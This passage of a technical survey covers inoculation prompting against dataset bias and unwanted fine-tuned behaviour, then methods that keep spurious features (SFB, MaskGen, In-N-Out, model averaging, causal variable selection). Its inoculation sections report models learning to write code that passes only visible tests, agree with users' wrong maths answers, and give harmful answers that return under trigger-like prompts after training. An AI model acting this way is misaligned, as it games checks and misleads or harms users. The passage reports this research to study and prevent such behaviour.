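For example, suppose a lukewarm restaurant review mentions the ambiance and has a score of 4 in the training set. Suppose also that the model gives that score a probability of 0.3 under an ordinary prompt, but 0.9 if the prompt states that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher. The cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, is then 0.11 instead of 1.20, so training on this review should change the weights much less.

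*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of reward. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x,C)$ be the probability that the model, before fine-tuning, gives answer $y$ to input $x$ in context $C$. If $r_0$ is the reward that the training data imply under the ordinary prompt $C_0$, then switching to the inoculation prompt $C_s$ changes it to

$$r_s(x,y)=r_0(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}$$

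where $\beta$ is a constant. The more the added sentence raises the probability of an answer, the less reward remains for learning to give it. A product of experts has a similar effect, except that the probabilities there come from a separate helper model.

Wichers and colleagues also derive a rough prediction of how much of the behaviour a model will show after training:

$$T_{\text{after}}=T_{\text{before}}+k\,(T_{\text{data}}-T_{\text{prompted}})$$

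Here $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the levels of the behaviour under an ordinary prompt before and after fine-tuning, and $T_{\text{data}}$ is its level in the training answers. $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level that the added sentence produces before fine-tuning. The factor $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

Suppose the behaviour has a level of 0.1 before training and 1 in the data, and $k$ is 0.9. Training with a sentence in the prompt that raises the level to 0.8 leaves the model at 0.28, whereas training with an unrelated sentence that doesn't change the level leaves it at 0.91. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini and eight traits, such as brevity and optimism, $k$ was close to 1, but somewhat lower when the changes were large.

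Tan and colleagues provide further evidence that the added sentence must elicit the behaviour to work. They first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on the capitalised Spanish answers. Adding "You are Bob." to the prompts reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as the direct instruction did, although the sentence doesn't mention Spanish. "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals.

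### The restaurant reviews

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a dataset bias by training Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. In one example, the reviewer complains about the service and calls the sushi disgusting, so the topics are food and service and the correct score is 0.

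They filtered the training set so that every review mentioning ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2, which left no bias-conflicting examples. They reversed the relation in the test set, so a model that relied on the ambiance tag would have low accuracy. They calculated accuracy for each of the five scores, took the average, and repeated the training at least ten times.

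Wichers and colleagues plot the accuracies without printing the values, but they describe the main differences:

| Training data | Sentence added in training | Accuracy with the relation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the correlation | None | Highest |
| Biased | Best description of the bias | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |
| Biased | A different topic named | Much lower than with ambiance named |
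| Biased | None | Much lower than with the best description |

The best inoculated model also did much better than Llama 3 had before fine-tuning, so it had learned something useful from the biased reviews. This is plausible because the added sentence describes which reviews score higher, but the model still had to learn from the text whether a particular review deserves a 3 or a 4.

The controls were sentences about other topics, stating that reviews in the food category, or in a fictitious shoe size category, had higher sentiment. If any fixed sentence could tie the learned behaviour to the training prompt, these should have worked about as well as a sentence stating the actual bias. Their poor results suggest that the content of the sentence matters, though a change of prompt may still contribute to the effect.

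Wichers and colleagues also tried training on the biased data as usual and adding a warning only at test time that reviews could have any score "regardless of category". This made little difference, and even the worst of the six inoculation sentences did substantially better. In a second version of the task, food was the misleading topic and the prompts did not list topics. Inoculation again beat all the baselines, so it does not depend on an explicit topic tag.

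To choose sentences without training a model for each one, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each sentence brought out the bias before fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3 each sentence and subtracted its accuracy on reversed reviews from its accuracy on reviews that followed the training pattern. The correlation between this difference and accuracy after inoculated training was 0.90. But they list only nine training prompts for this task, including one with no added sentence and the two about other topics. Part of the correlation may therefore just reflect the difference between prompts that mention ambiance and prompts that don't.

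The other three experiments concern undesirable behaviour that is not tied to a feature of the input. Inoculation reduced how much models learned to write code that passes only the visible test, agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems, and write rude Reddit replies. The correlations between how well a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it inoculated against it were lower in these experiments, at 0.57 to 0.69.

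### Finding a sentence that works

Stating the bias in the prompt requires someone to know about it and be able to describe it. This is easy for a topic tag but much harder for the thousands of weak word correlations in SNLI. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement by identifying the unwanted feature automatically and preventing fine-tuning from creating new reliance on it.

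Even for a known bias, small changes in wording can affect how well the prompt works. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. For the restaurant reviews, stating that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment worked better than telling the model to give them a higher score. Specifying the scores for each kind of review worked slightly worse than saying "higher".

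A developer can test candidate inoculation prompts on the model before fine-tuning, but this fails if the model doesn't follow instructions well. None of the prompts made Qwen 2 7B, a base model without instruction tuning, write code that passed only the visible test. Some of them still prevented it from learning to do so during fine-tuning, and a developer could not have predicted this by testing the prompts beforehand. For models with safety training, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to elicit it, perhaps because the models refused. The paper proposes adapters, small sets of added weights, as an alternative to prompts.

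A sentence added to the training prompt can also suppress something the developer wants the model to learn. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and asked for playfulness in the training prompts. The model learned little playfulness, as intended, but also little empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Telling a model in the prompt that negation indicates contradiction could have a similar drawback in natural language inference, where negation often does signal contradiction, though nobody appears to have tested this.

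Longer training may also weaken the effect. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in the coding and Reddit experiments, and suggest that fine-tuning gradually changes how the model interprets the added sentence. Mixing in ordinary instruction-following data might prevent this, but they did not test it.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation can make the bias depend on the prompt instead of removing it. When Wichers and colleagues put the sentence about ambiance back at test time, the inoculated model relied on the shortcut more than a model trained on the same reviews without the sentence. This matters little if the sentence never appears in deployment, but other prompts can have a similar effect.

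Most of the evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues largely prevented this by training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." But the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back harmful answers in models they had trained on insecure code.

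In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with three datasets. Inoculated models gave acceptable answers to standard test questions but harmful ones when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. Some of these prompts were harmless or meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Training the models on answers they had generated themselves, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

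Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on five sets of harmful advice, adding the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt each time. On average, 1.2% of the answers to unrelated questions were harmful with no system prompt, and 48.1% were harmful with the inoculation prompt. Some of that increase may come from the model following the instruction, as it might have before training.

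*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) controls better for the effect of the cues themselves by using an invented word in place of an ordinary description of the behaviour. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the model gave harmful answers at the same low rate with or without cues related to that word. After fine-tuning, every cue raised the rate, so the cues alone can't explain the increase.

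Kwon and colleagues also investigated why some prompts bring the behaviour back and others don't. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activations just before it answered and measured their similarity to the average activations on the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of harmful answers was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted the rate less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

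The difference was larger when the unwanted behaviour was writing in capitals. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activation similarity, but slightly negative for text similarity. A developer who looks only for prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could therefore miss some that restore the behaviour. These correlations don't prove that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

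The ambiance shortcut may be less likely to return by accident. Wichers and colleagues' warning that scores do not depend on category slightly improved accuracy for most of the inoculated models, but some prompts with the opposite meaning made Dubiński and colleagues' models worse. However, the warning was only one sentence, tested on one task.

Further training may reduce the problem. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, report that consistency training makes harmful answers less likely to return. This method trains the model to answer a prompt that contains a cue as it would answer the same prompt without the cue. It works only if the answer without the cue is already good.

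*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven versions of consistency training on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In models that had learned the ambiance shortcut without inoculation, the training had almost no overall effect on the shortcut. These methods train a model mainly on its own answers, which may already reflect the shortcut.

### Compared with removing the bias

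In the restaurant experiment, removing the correlation from the training data worked better than describing it in the prompt. But neither reweighting nor a helper model could have removed the correlation using only the biased reviews, because none of them conflicted with the bias. Deleting the topic tags would not have been enough either, because the reviews still mention the ambiance.

Inoculation's main advantage over these methods is that it needs no counterexamples. Counterfactual editing could create the missing reviews, but someone would have to write or check them, whereas inoculation only requires adding one sentence to the prompt. Wichers and colleagues did not compare the two methods or test how many real counterexamples would work as well as the best inoculation sentence.

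Data without the correlation also don't train the model to use the shortcut, so no prompt can bring it back. Diluting bad data does not have this advantage. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. The harmless chat contained no code, so the mixture had no examples of good answers in the context where the bad ones appeared.

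## Proofs and tests of keeping spurious features in use

The methods described so far try to produce a model that ignores the spurious feature, so they also discard any useful information it carries. On the animal photos, the background classifier scored 5% when the usual relation between animal and background reversed. Anyone who knew about the reversal could flip its predictions and be right 95% of the time, ten points better than using shape alone. A changed relation can be as informative as the old one, but using it requires some way to learn the new relation.

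### Learning what a feature means in a new setting

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose finding out from unlabelled examples. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), uses stable features to relearn what the unstable ones mean in each new setting:

1. Train on labelled data from several settings, separate the stable features from the unstable ones, and fit a classifier to the stable ones.
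2. In the new setting, use this classifier to label examples provisionally.
3. Fit another classifier that predicts the provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct its probabilities for the errors in the provisional labels, and combine them with the stable classifier's probabilities.

The key assumption is that stable and unstable features are independent given the label within each setting. Among cows in one region, for example, the ground must not affect how easy it is to recognise the animal's shape. The stable features must also predict the label better than chance. If both conditions hold and the stable classifier's probabilities are accurate, SFB provably approaches the best possible classifier for the new setting as the number of unlabelled examples grows. This holds even if the stable features are only slightly better than chance, though SFB then needs more examples.

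For the correction, let $\hat Y$ be the provisional label, $X_U$ the unstable feature, and $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ the shares of class 0 and class 1 that get the right provisional label. Because of the independence assumption, these shares are the same for every value of $X_U$, so

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid X_U]=\varepsilon_1\Pr[Y=1\mid X_U]+(1-\varepsilon_0)\Pr[Y=0\mid X_U]$$

and solving for the true label gives

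$$\Pr[Y=1\mid X_U]=\frac{\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid X_U]+\varepsilon_0-1}{\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1-1}$$

SFB estimates $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ from the stable classifier's confidence, which is why its probabilities must be accurate.

### Reading colour in reverse

Eastwood and colleagues test SFB on a version of the coloured digits with two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training settings, but it matches the label only 10% of the time in the test setting.

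The provisional labels come from shape, so they agree with colour when both are right or both are wrong. This happens in 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% of cases, a figure that anyone can measure without true labels. The formula then gives (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 10%, which is the true rate. (Eastwood and colleagues use probabilities instead of hard labels. The agreement is then 40%, but the result is the same.)

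SFB combines the features by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of the two classes, which are even here. Suppose a digit's shape favours the lower class at odds of 3 to 1, and its colour would also have suggested the lower class in training. That colour now favours the higher class at 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 3 to 9 and SFB predicts the higher class. The reversed colour pattern outweighs shape whenever the two disagree, so SFB's accuracy is 90%, compared with 75% for the provisional labels.

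This depends on the correction. With the uncorrected figure of 30%, colour would give odds of only 7 to 3 against the lower class, so shape would decide every case where the two disagree, and accuracy would stay at 75%.

The experiment came close to these figures. Standard training scored 27.9% in the test setting. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training setting, scored 69.7%. SFB scored 70.6% before adapting to the test setting and 88.1% afterwards, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on labelled data from that setting.

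Further runs varied how often colour matched the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including for models that adapted to the test setting by training on their own predictions.

| Colour matches label in | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.5 | 70.6 | 52.5 | 34.7 | 16.4 |
| Standard, then own predictions | 90.0 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 30.1 | 9.9 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
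| IRM, then own predictions | 89.4 | 68.7 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 87.2 |
| SFB | 90.5 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 88.7 |

Adaptation made the standard model worse when colour was misleading, because its predictions already relied on colour and training on them increased that reliance. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) similarly reports that some adaptation methods did worse than standard training on three benchmarks with spurious correlations. IRM's predictions were better to adapt to, but doing so without a correction lowered accuracy by six points when colour carried no information. SFB lost less than one point in that case.

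With one round of adaptation and no correction, SFB reached 78.0% accuracy. Adding the correction and adjusting the stable classifier's confidence raised this to 84.9%, and five rounds, each using the improved predictions as provisional labels, raised it to 88.7%. The theorem doesn't cover repeated rounds. Eastwood and colleagues also used labelled data from the test domain to choose settings for every method they trained on the digits, which a developer without such labels couldn't do.

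### Photos and tissue samples

Gains were smaller on PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Researchers train models on three of these styles and test them on the fourth. Standard training averaged 78.0%, and SFB averaged 78.8% before adaptation and 81.2% after it. There is no reason to expect the independence assumption to hold for these images, so the improvement suggests that SFB can tolerate some violations of it.

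SFB had no real advantage on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals that stain and photograph their samples differently. Standard training and IRM both scored 90.2% at the test hospital, and SFB scored 90.3%. Earlier work had reported about 70% for standard training and IRM. Eastwood and colleagues gained the extra 20 points just by using a lower learning rate and stopping training earlier. As with the BAR photos of actions, comparing a method with the older baseline would have made it look much better than it was.

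Eastwood and colleagues conclude that SFB should help only where relying on stable features already improves accuracy in new settings. The coloured digits meet this condition by design. On Camelyon17, IRM did no better than standard training, so SFB had little to build on.

### When the stable features are a poor guide

If the independence assumption fails, unlabelled data may not be enough to learn how to use the unstable feature. Suppose a stable and an unstable feature are independent coin flips. In one setting, the label is 1 only when both are heads. In another, it is 1 only when the stable feature is heads and the unstable one is tails. Heads on the unstable feature therefore makes a label of 1 more likely in the first setting and less likely in the second. But the unlabelled data look identical in both, and the stable feature predicts the label equally well, so no method could tell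 the settings apart without labels or further assumptions.

Some violations are less serious. Eastwood and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which the unstable feature depended directly on the stable one, and SFB still scored 88.6%, close to the 90% they give as achievable. They argue informally that the correction usually helps even without independence, but they do not prove it.

The test examples should also come from one setting. If half of the digits came from a setting where colour matched the label 90% of the time and half from one where it matched 10% of the time, SFB would estimate that colour matched the label 50% of the time. It would then predict from shape alone, which is safe but no more accurate than never using colour.

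Finding stable features is also difficult. SFB needs labelled data from several settings to find them, and Zhou and colleagues' proof about hidden stable features suggests that no efficient algorithm can find them in some cases. Even on the digits, SFB's result depends on the training method. It reached about 88% with IRM and with each of two alternatives, but only 77.0% with a fourth method.

Changes in class frequency cause a different problem. Suppose a cow is three times as likely as a camel to appear as a certain blurred shape. Where the two animals are equally common, that shape has a 75% chance of being a cow. Where only a tenth of the animals are cows, the chance is 25%. So shape is not stable in the sense SFB requires, even though cows look the same in both places.

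*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called BAG. It assumes only that each kind of animal looks the same everywhere, and it measures the error rates of the provisional labels on training data, where the true labels are known. It also uses the background to estimate which training setting a photo resembles, and weights several predictors based on that estimate. This can help when shape is too unclear to give useful provisional labels.

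BAG averaged 83.4% on PACS, about two points more than SFB, and 44.8% on the larger dataset DomainNet, where SFB scored 43.5%. These results are only modest evidence for keeping the bias. GMDG, another recent method for training on several settings, scored 81.5% on PACS and 44.6% on DomainNet, just 0.2 points below BAG.

### Using both kinds of feature without test data

Adapting a model to every new hospital or region takes time and expertise. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) describes MaskGen, an alternative that keeps the same weights everywhere. MaskGen trains a network to outline organs, blood vessels or tumours in three-dimensional scans. The network receives the raw scan and features from a pretrained model whose output changes little between types of scanner. During training, MaskGen blanks out a random part of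 this input each time, so the network can't rely on the raw scan alone.

The table gives Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training and test data | Standard training | SFB | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI | 38.9 | 38.8 | 46.2 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 41.0 | 47.8 |
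| Heart, more severe disease | 63.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Abdomen, different MRI phase | 25.3 | 30.4 | 46.0 |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 |

MaskGen did better than SFB on five of the six tasks, although only SFB had access to unlabelled test data. In validation tests, adding the raw scan to the stable features without masking lowered the score on three of the six datasets. Adding it with the best masking rate raised the score on all six, by 0.5 to 5.9 points.

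The supporting theory is weaker than these results. Diaz and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that training with masks can't end in a model that ignores the stable features. They also prove that the best predictor for any one setting uses both kinds of feature. But that predictor can differ between settings, and MaskGen uses the same one everywhere. Masking doesn't stop a model from using the unstable features as it learned to in training, so a reversal like the one in the coloured digits could still mislead it. The changes in the scans tested here may have been less harmful.

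### Extra information as an input or a target

Developers often have extra information about each example, such as climate records for the place in a satellite image. A model can take this information as an input or learn to predict it before training on the actual task. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that these two uses can have opposite effects on robustness.

Their theory is about linear models. The ordinary input $x$, such as an image, determines a few useful features $w$. The target $y$ and the extra information $z$ both depend on $w$ and on something the image doesn't reveal, $u$:

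$$y=\theta_w^{\top}w+\theta_u^{\top}u+\epsilon,\qquad z=Aw+Cu$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise. As an input, $z$ reveals $u$ and so improves predictions on data like the training set. But the model learns the weight on $z$ with some error, and if $u$ varies much more in the new data, it magnifies that error. Xie and colleagues construct a case in which a model with $z$ as an input does worse out of distribution than one without it, whatever the number of labelled examples.

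Learning to predict $z$ from $x$ avoids this risk, because the final model doesn't need $z$. It also reveals which few combinations of the inputs make up $w$, so the model has less to learn from the labelled examples. Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{ood}}(\hat f_{\text{out}})]\le\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{ood}}(\hat f_{\text{bs}})]$$

where $R_{\text{ood}}$ is the out-of-distribution error, $\hat f_{\text{out}}$ is the model that first learns to predict $z$, and $\hat f_{\text{bs}}$ is a baseline that ignores $z$ altogether. This holds for any shift in $x$ and $u$ that meets some mild conditions, given unlimited unlabelled data and at least as many labelled examples as $x$ and $u$ have dimensions in total. It does not cover a change in how $y$ depends on $w$ and $u$, so pretraining offers no guarantee if the meaning of the features themselves changes.

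In-N-Out combines both uses in three steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples with the extra information as an input, and use it to label more examples from the training setting.
2. Pretrain another model to predict the extra information from the ordinary inputs, using unlabelled examples from both the training setting and the new one.
3. Fine-tune this second model on the true and provisional labels, without giving it the extra information.

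The provisional labels pass on what the extra information shows about the training setting, much as in robust self-training. The pretraining step is new.

Xie and colleagues tried this on two remote sensing tasks. The first was recognising cropland in satellite images of the US Midwest, with location and additional colour bands as the extra information. The labelled images came from three states and the out-of-distribution test images from two others. The second was classifying land cover from satellite measurements over time, with climate data as the extra information and Africa as the out-of-distribution region. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

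| Use of the extra information | Cropland, same states | Cropland, new states | Land cover, outside Africa | Land cover, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| As an input | 95.3 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 54.8 |
| As a pretraining target | 95.1 | 91.6 | 72.5 | 61.0 |
| In-N-Out | 95.5 | 91.9 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

In-N-Out scored about 1 to 2 points higher in distribution and 2 to 3 points higher out of distribution than training without the extra information. Most of the out-of-distribution gain came from pretraining, and In-N-Out's further gains of 0.3 and 0.5 points are within the variation between runs. It helped more clearly on land cover outside Africa, where it recovered the accuracy that pretraining alone had lost.

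Some extra inputs improved accuracy. When Xie and colleagues removed location from the cropland inputs but kept the colour bands, accuracy in the new states rose from six points below the baseline to 1.5 points above it. The model given location had apparently learned facts about particular places that were no use elsewhere. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender and the new setting was people wearing hats, adding attributes such as makeup and beards as inputs improved accuracy in both the original and new settings.

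The method also needs unlabelled examples from the new setting. In a smaller land cover experiment with equal amounts of pretraining data, accuracy in Africa was 57.7% when none of that data came from Africa and 59.8% when half did. A developer who doesn't know where the model will be used therefore loses much of the benefit.

### Averaging models that use different shortcuts

A third way of keeping spurious features needs neither unlabelled test data nor extra variables. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that a model can be more robust if it relies on many spurious features instead of a few, because many features are less likely to all mislead it in the same direction.

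They illustrate this with camels, cows and dogs. In the training photos, camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs have black fur and are indoors. One model uses shape and background, while another uses shape and fur. The test photo shows a brown dog on grass.

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
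| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right. They agree on the evidence from shape, and their errors point to different animals.

Lin and colleagues also analyse a larger case with three classes, in which each model uses two stable features and three spurious ones, all equally strong. In the new setting, each spurious feature takes a random value with probability $p$, independently of the others. A model makes a mistake when all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, and half the time when two do and the third points to the other wrong class. At $p=0.9$, this adds up to an error rate of 13.5%. Averaging two models that share no features lowers it to 2.7%, because five or six spurious features usually have to point to the same wrong class before the average fails. (The formula that Lin and colleagues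 print for a single model, $p^3/9$, gives 8.1%, apparently because it undercounts ties. The average is better either way.)

To test this, they made a set of digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which perfectly predicted the digit in training. They trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and averaged their outputs. The table shows test accuracy in per cent when each patch was unreliable with probability $p$.

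| $p$ | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.8 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 55.3 |
| 0.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 |

Averaging helped at every level, but it did not make the networks robust. At $p=0.9$ they still misclassified most digits, whereas a network that had learned the digits' shapes would presumably have done far better.

Averaging can also help with natural images. WiSE-FT, an earlier method, averages the weights of CLIP, a pretrained image model, with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across five out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet, mean accuracy was 58.1% for CLIP, 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy and 63.0% for the combined model. The combined model correctly classified some images that both of the others got wrong, as in the example of the dog. This fits the theory, although the experiment doesn't show that spurious features caused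 the errors.

The two models need to be similarly good and similarly confident. In the theory, adding a model that had learned no stable features to one that had learned five made the result worse. In WiSE-FT, the fine-tuned copy was too confident. On one of the five test sets, it was right on 37% of images but gave its answers an average probability above 70%, so its mistakes had too much influence on the combined model. When Lin and colleagues changed the fine-tuning to make the copy less confident, the combined model's average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

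For averaging to help, the models must above all rely on different shortcuts. On digits with a single spurious colour, averaging gave little improvement because both networks had learned the same cue. If two networks both sorted the animal photos by background, they and their average would make the same mistakes.

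## Evidence from shifts that occur in real data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the bias or chose how far it would shift. Real hospitals, regions and years differ in ways nobody planned, and many relations in the data can change slightly at once. When models are judged by average accuracy, these real shifts provide stronger evidence for keeping all the features than the controlled experiments do.

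### Sixteen tasks with tabular data

A common argument for removing features is that the causes of a label keep their relation to it when the setting changes, while other correlations may not. If so, a model that uses only causes should transfer better. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, work, education and politics. For income, they trained models on people in most regions of the United States and tested them on people in New England. For unemployment, they tested the models on people without a high school diploma.

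They sorted the variables in each task using published research and, for two hospital tasks, a medical practitioner's advice. They called a variable causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. A wider set, the arguably causal variables, also included those that might affect the label and those that both affect it and are affected by it. The remaining variables were effects of the label or had no clear causal link to it. In the diabetes task, education was causal and high blood pressure was an effect. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain.

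On all 16 tasks, models trained on every variable were at least as accurate as models trained on either smaller set, within the margin of error, both in and out of distribution. On seven tasks, models with only the causal variables did little more than predict the most common answer. Adding effects of the label to the causal variables improved out-of-distribution accuracy on all five tasks that had such effects, although the effects alone sometimes predicted very badly in the new setting. IRM and similar methods for finding invariant features never beat standard training on the arguably causal variables. Nastl and Hardt cite *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which reported a similar result for images, with no specialised method consistently beating standard training.

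The choice of variables can matter more on some tasks than on others. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) tuned a neural network on several of the same tasks. They also ran IRM, whose accuracy was identical in every run on three of the tasks, apparently because it gave everyone the most common answer. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Task | Most common answer | Neural network |
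|---|---|---|
| Income | 60.2% | 81.5% |
| Food stamps | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| Unemployment | 94.8% | 96.0% |

A poor choice of variables could lower performance by about 21 points on income but only about one on unemployment, so the unemployment result is weak evidence either way.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether their sorting mattered by training models on 500 random subsets of the variables in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, ASSISTments, which is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. All the better subsets lacked the variable that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. That variable is almost certainly a cause of the answer, but the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones.

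Variables with no clear causal link to the outcome often improved predictions. Marital status helped predict income in New England, and the hospital's identity helped predict sepsis. The sepsis task tested models on patients whose length of stay differed from that of the training patients. Hospital identity can remain a good cue if both groups come from the same hospitals, but it would be much less useful for patients at a new hospital.

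Nastl and Hardt offer a partial explanation. If two settings differ only in how common each combination of inputs is, the best possible classifier for one is also the best for the other. Standard models often come close to this classifier on tabular data. The animal photos don't meet this condition when the backgrounds reverse, because the same blurred shape on grass is then more likely to be a camel.

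These results are for accuracy over a whole test set or, in one check, accuracy averaged over the two labels. Accuracy may still have fallen for smaller groups. In Khani and Liang's image experiments, keeping a feature raised average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy.

### An unobserved cause that differs between settings

Reddy and colleagues attribute the value of non-causal variables to hidden confounding, in which an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the label. If its distribution differs between settings, the relation between inputs and label will differ too. For instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and the number of families on food stamps. If the dataset doesn't record those policies, a variable that merely reflects them can stand in for them.

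They illustrate the problem with a linear simulation. The hidden variable is $U$, the observed input is $X$ and the outcome is $Y$:

$$X=0.3\,U+e_X,\qquad Y=X-2U+e_Y$$

where $e_X$ and $e_Y$ are noise. $U$ averages −2 in one training setting and 2 in the other. For a given value of $U$, raising $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1. But $X$ tends to be high where $U$ is high, and a high $U$ lowers $Y$.

Suppose $U$ and both noise terms have a variance of 1 within each setting. The best-fitting line within either setting then has a slope of 0.45, but the best-fitting line for the combined data has a slope of −1.07. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found within every group reverses in the combined data. In a new setting where $U$ averages 4, the average outcome is −6.8, but the line fitted to the combined data predicts about −1.3.

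IRM and group DRO also learned the wrong trend in this kind of simulation. Giving the model summary statistics for each setting, such as the mean of $X$, restored the upward slope. Predictions improved further when Reddy and colleagues added variables that depend on $U$ but have no effect on $Y$. These variables are spurious in the causal sense, but removing them would make the model less robust because they carry information about what has shifted.

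The results on real data fit this account less clearly. The table shows average out-of-distribution accuracy (%) on tasks from Nastl and Hardt's study. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and risk extrapolation penalises differences in loss between training settings.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
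| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the improvement came from adding variables that may well be causes. Adding the remaining variables raised XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.3 points and slightly lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. These figures are averages over five random choices of training settings for each method, so better tuning could change these small differences. The experiment shows that selecting causes strictly discards useful information, but it is weak evidence that clearly non-causal variables help.

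Reddy and colleagues also try to prove that models should learn relations specific to each setting. They measure success by mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $\phi(X)$ is what the model extracts from the inputs, $E$ the setting and $\hat Y$ the prediction, their main result is

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\phi(X);Y\mid E)-I(\phi(X);Y\mid\hat Y)$$

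The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the label within each setting, and the second is the part of that information the prediction does not use.

This equation does not hold in general. The proof relies on two inequalities that can both be true only if both are equalities. Suppose every patient at one hospital is ill and has a dark scan, while every patient at another is healthy and has a light one. Darkness then predicts illness perfectly and, if the hospitals are the same size, provides one bit of information about it. But within each hospital, darkness provides no information about illness, so the right-hand side is zero. The simulation still shows that hidden confounding can mislead a model, but the general argument for setting-specific relations needs a different proof.

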